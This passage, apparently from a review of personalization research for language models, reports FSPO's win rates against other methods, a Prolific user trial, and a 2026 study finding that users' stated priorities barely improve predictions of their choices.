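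Training a model to use such prompts makes a large difference. *FSPO* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to use a few of a user's choices when answering. The table shows how often a language-model judge, given each simulated user's persona, chose each method's answers over the original model's.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
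| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Preference training, apparently without the user's choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user before answering | 90.3% |
| The user's true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The true persona did best, but the judge used the same text, so its score is an upper limit rather than a realistic alternative. If the third row shows training without personal information, such training accounts for about two thirds of FSPO's gain over the original model, much as the shared reward did in PReF's trial on PRISM.

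The FSPO team also tested their model with 50 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific, using 11 questions. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's in 68.2% of cases, and to those of a version fine-tuned on varied answers in 72.3%. The first figure is close to PReF's 67%, but the original model was much smaller than GPT-4o. This trial also did not compare the model's answers with answers based on another person's choices.

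Real users don't come with a complete persona, and their own accounts of what they want may be of limited use. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Participants who said that a quality mattered to them favoured models that other people saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality, which an assistant would need to tailor its writing to them. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a stronger model of everyone's pooled choices.
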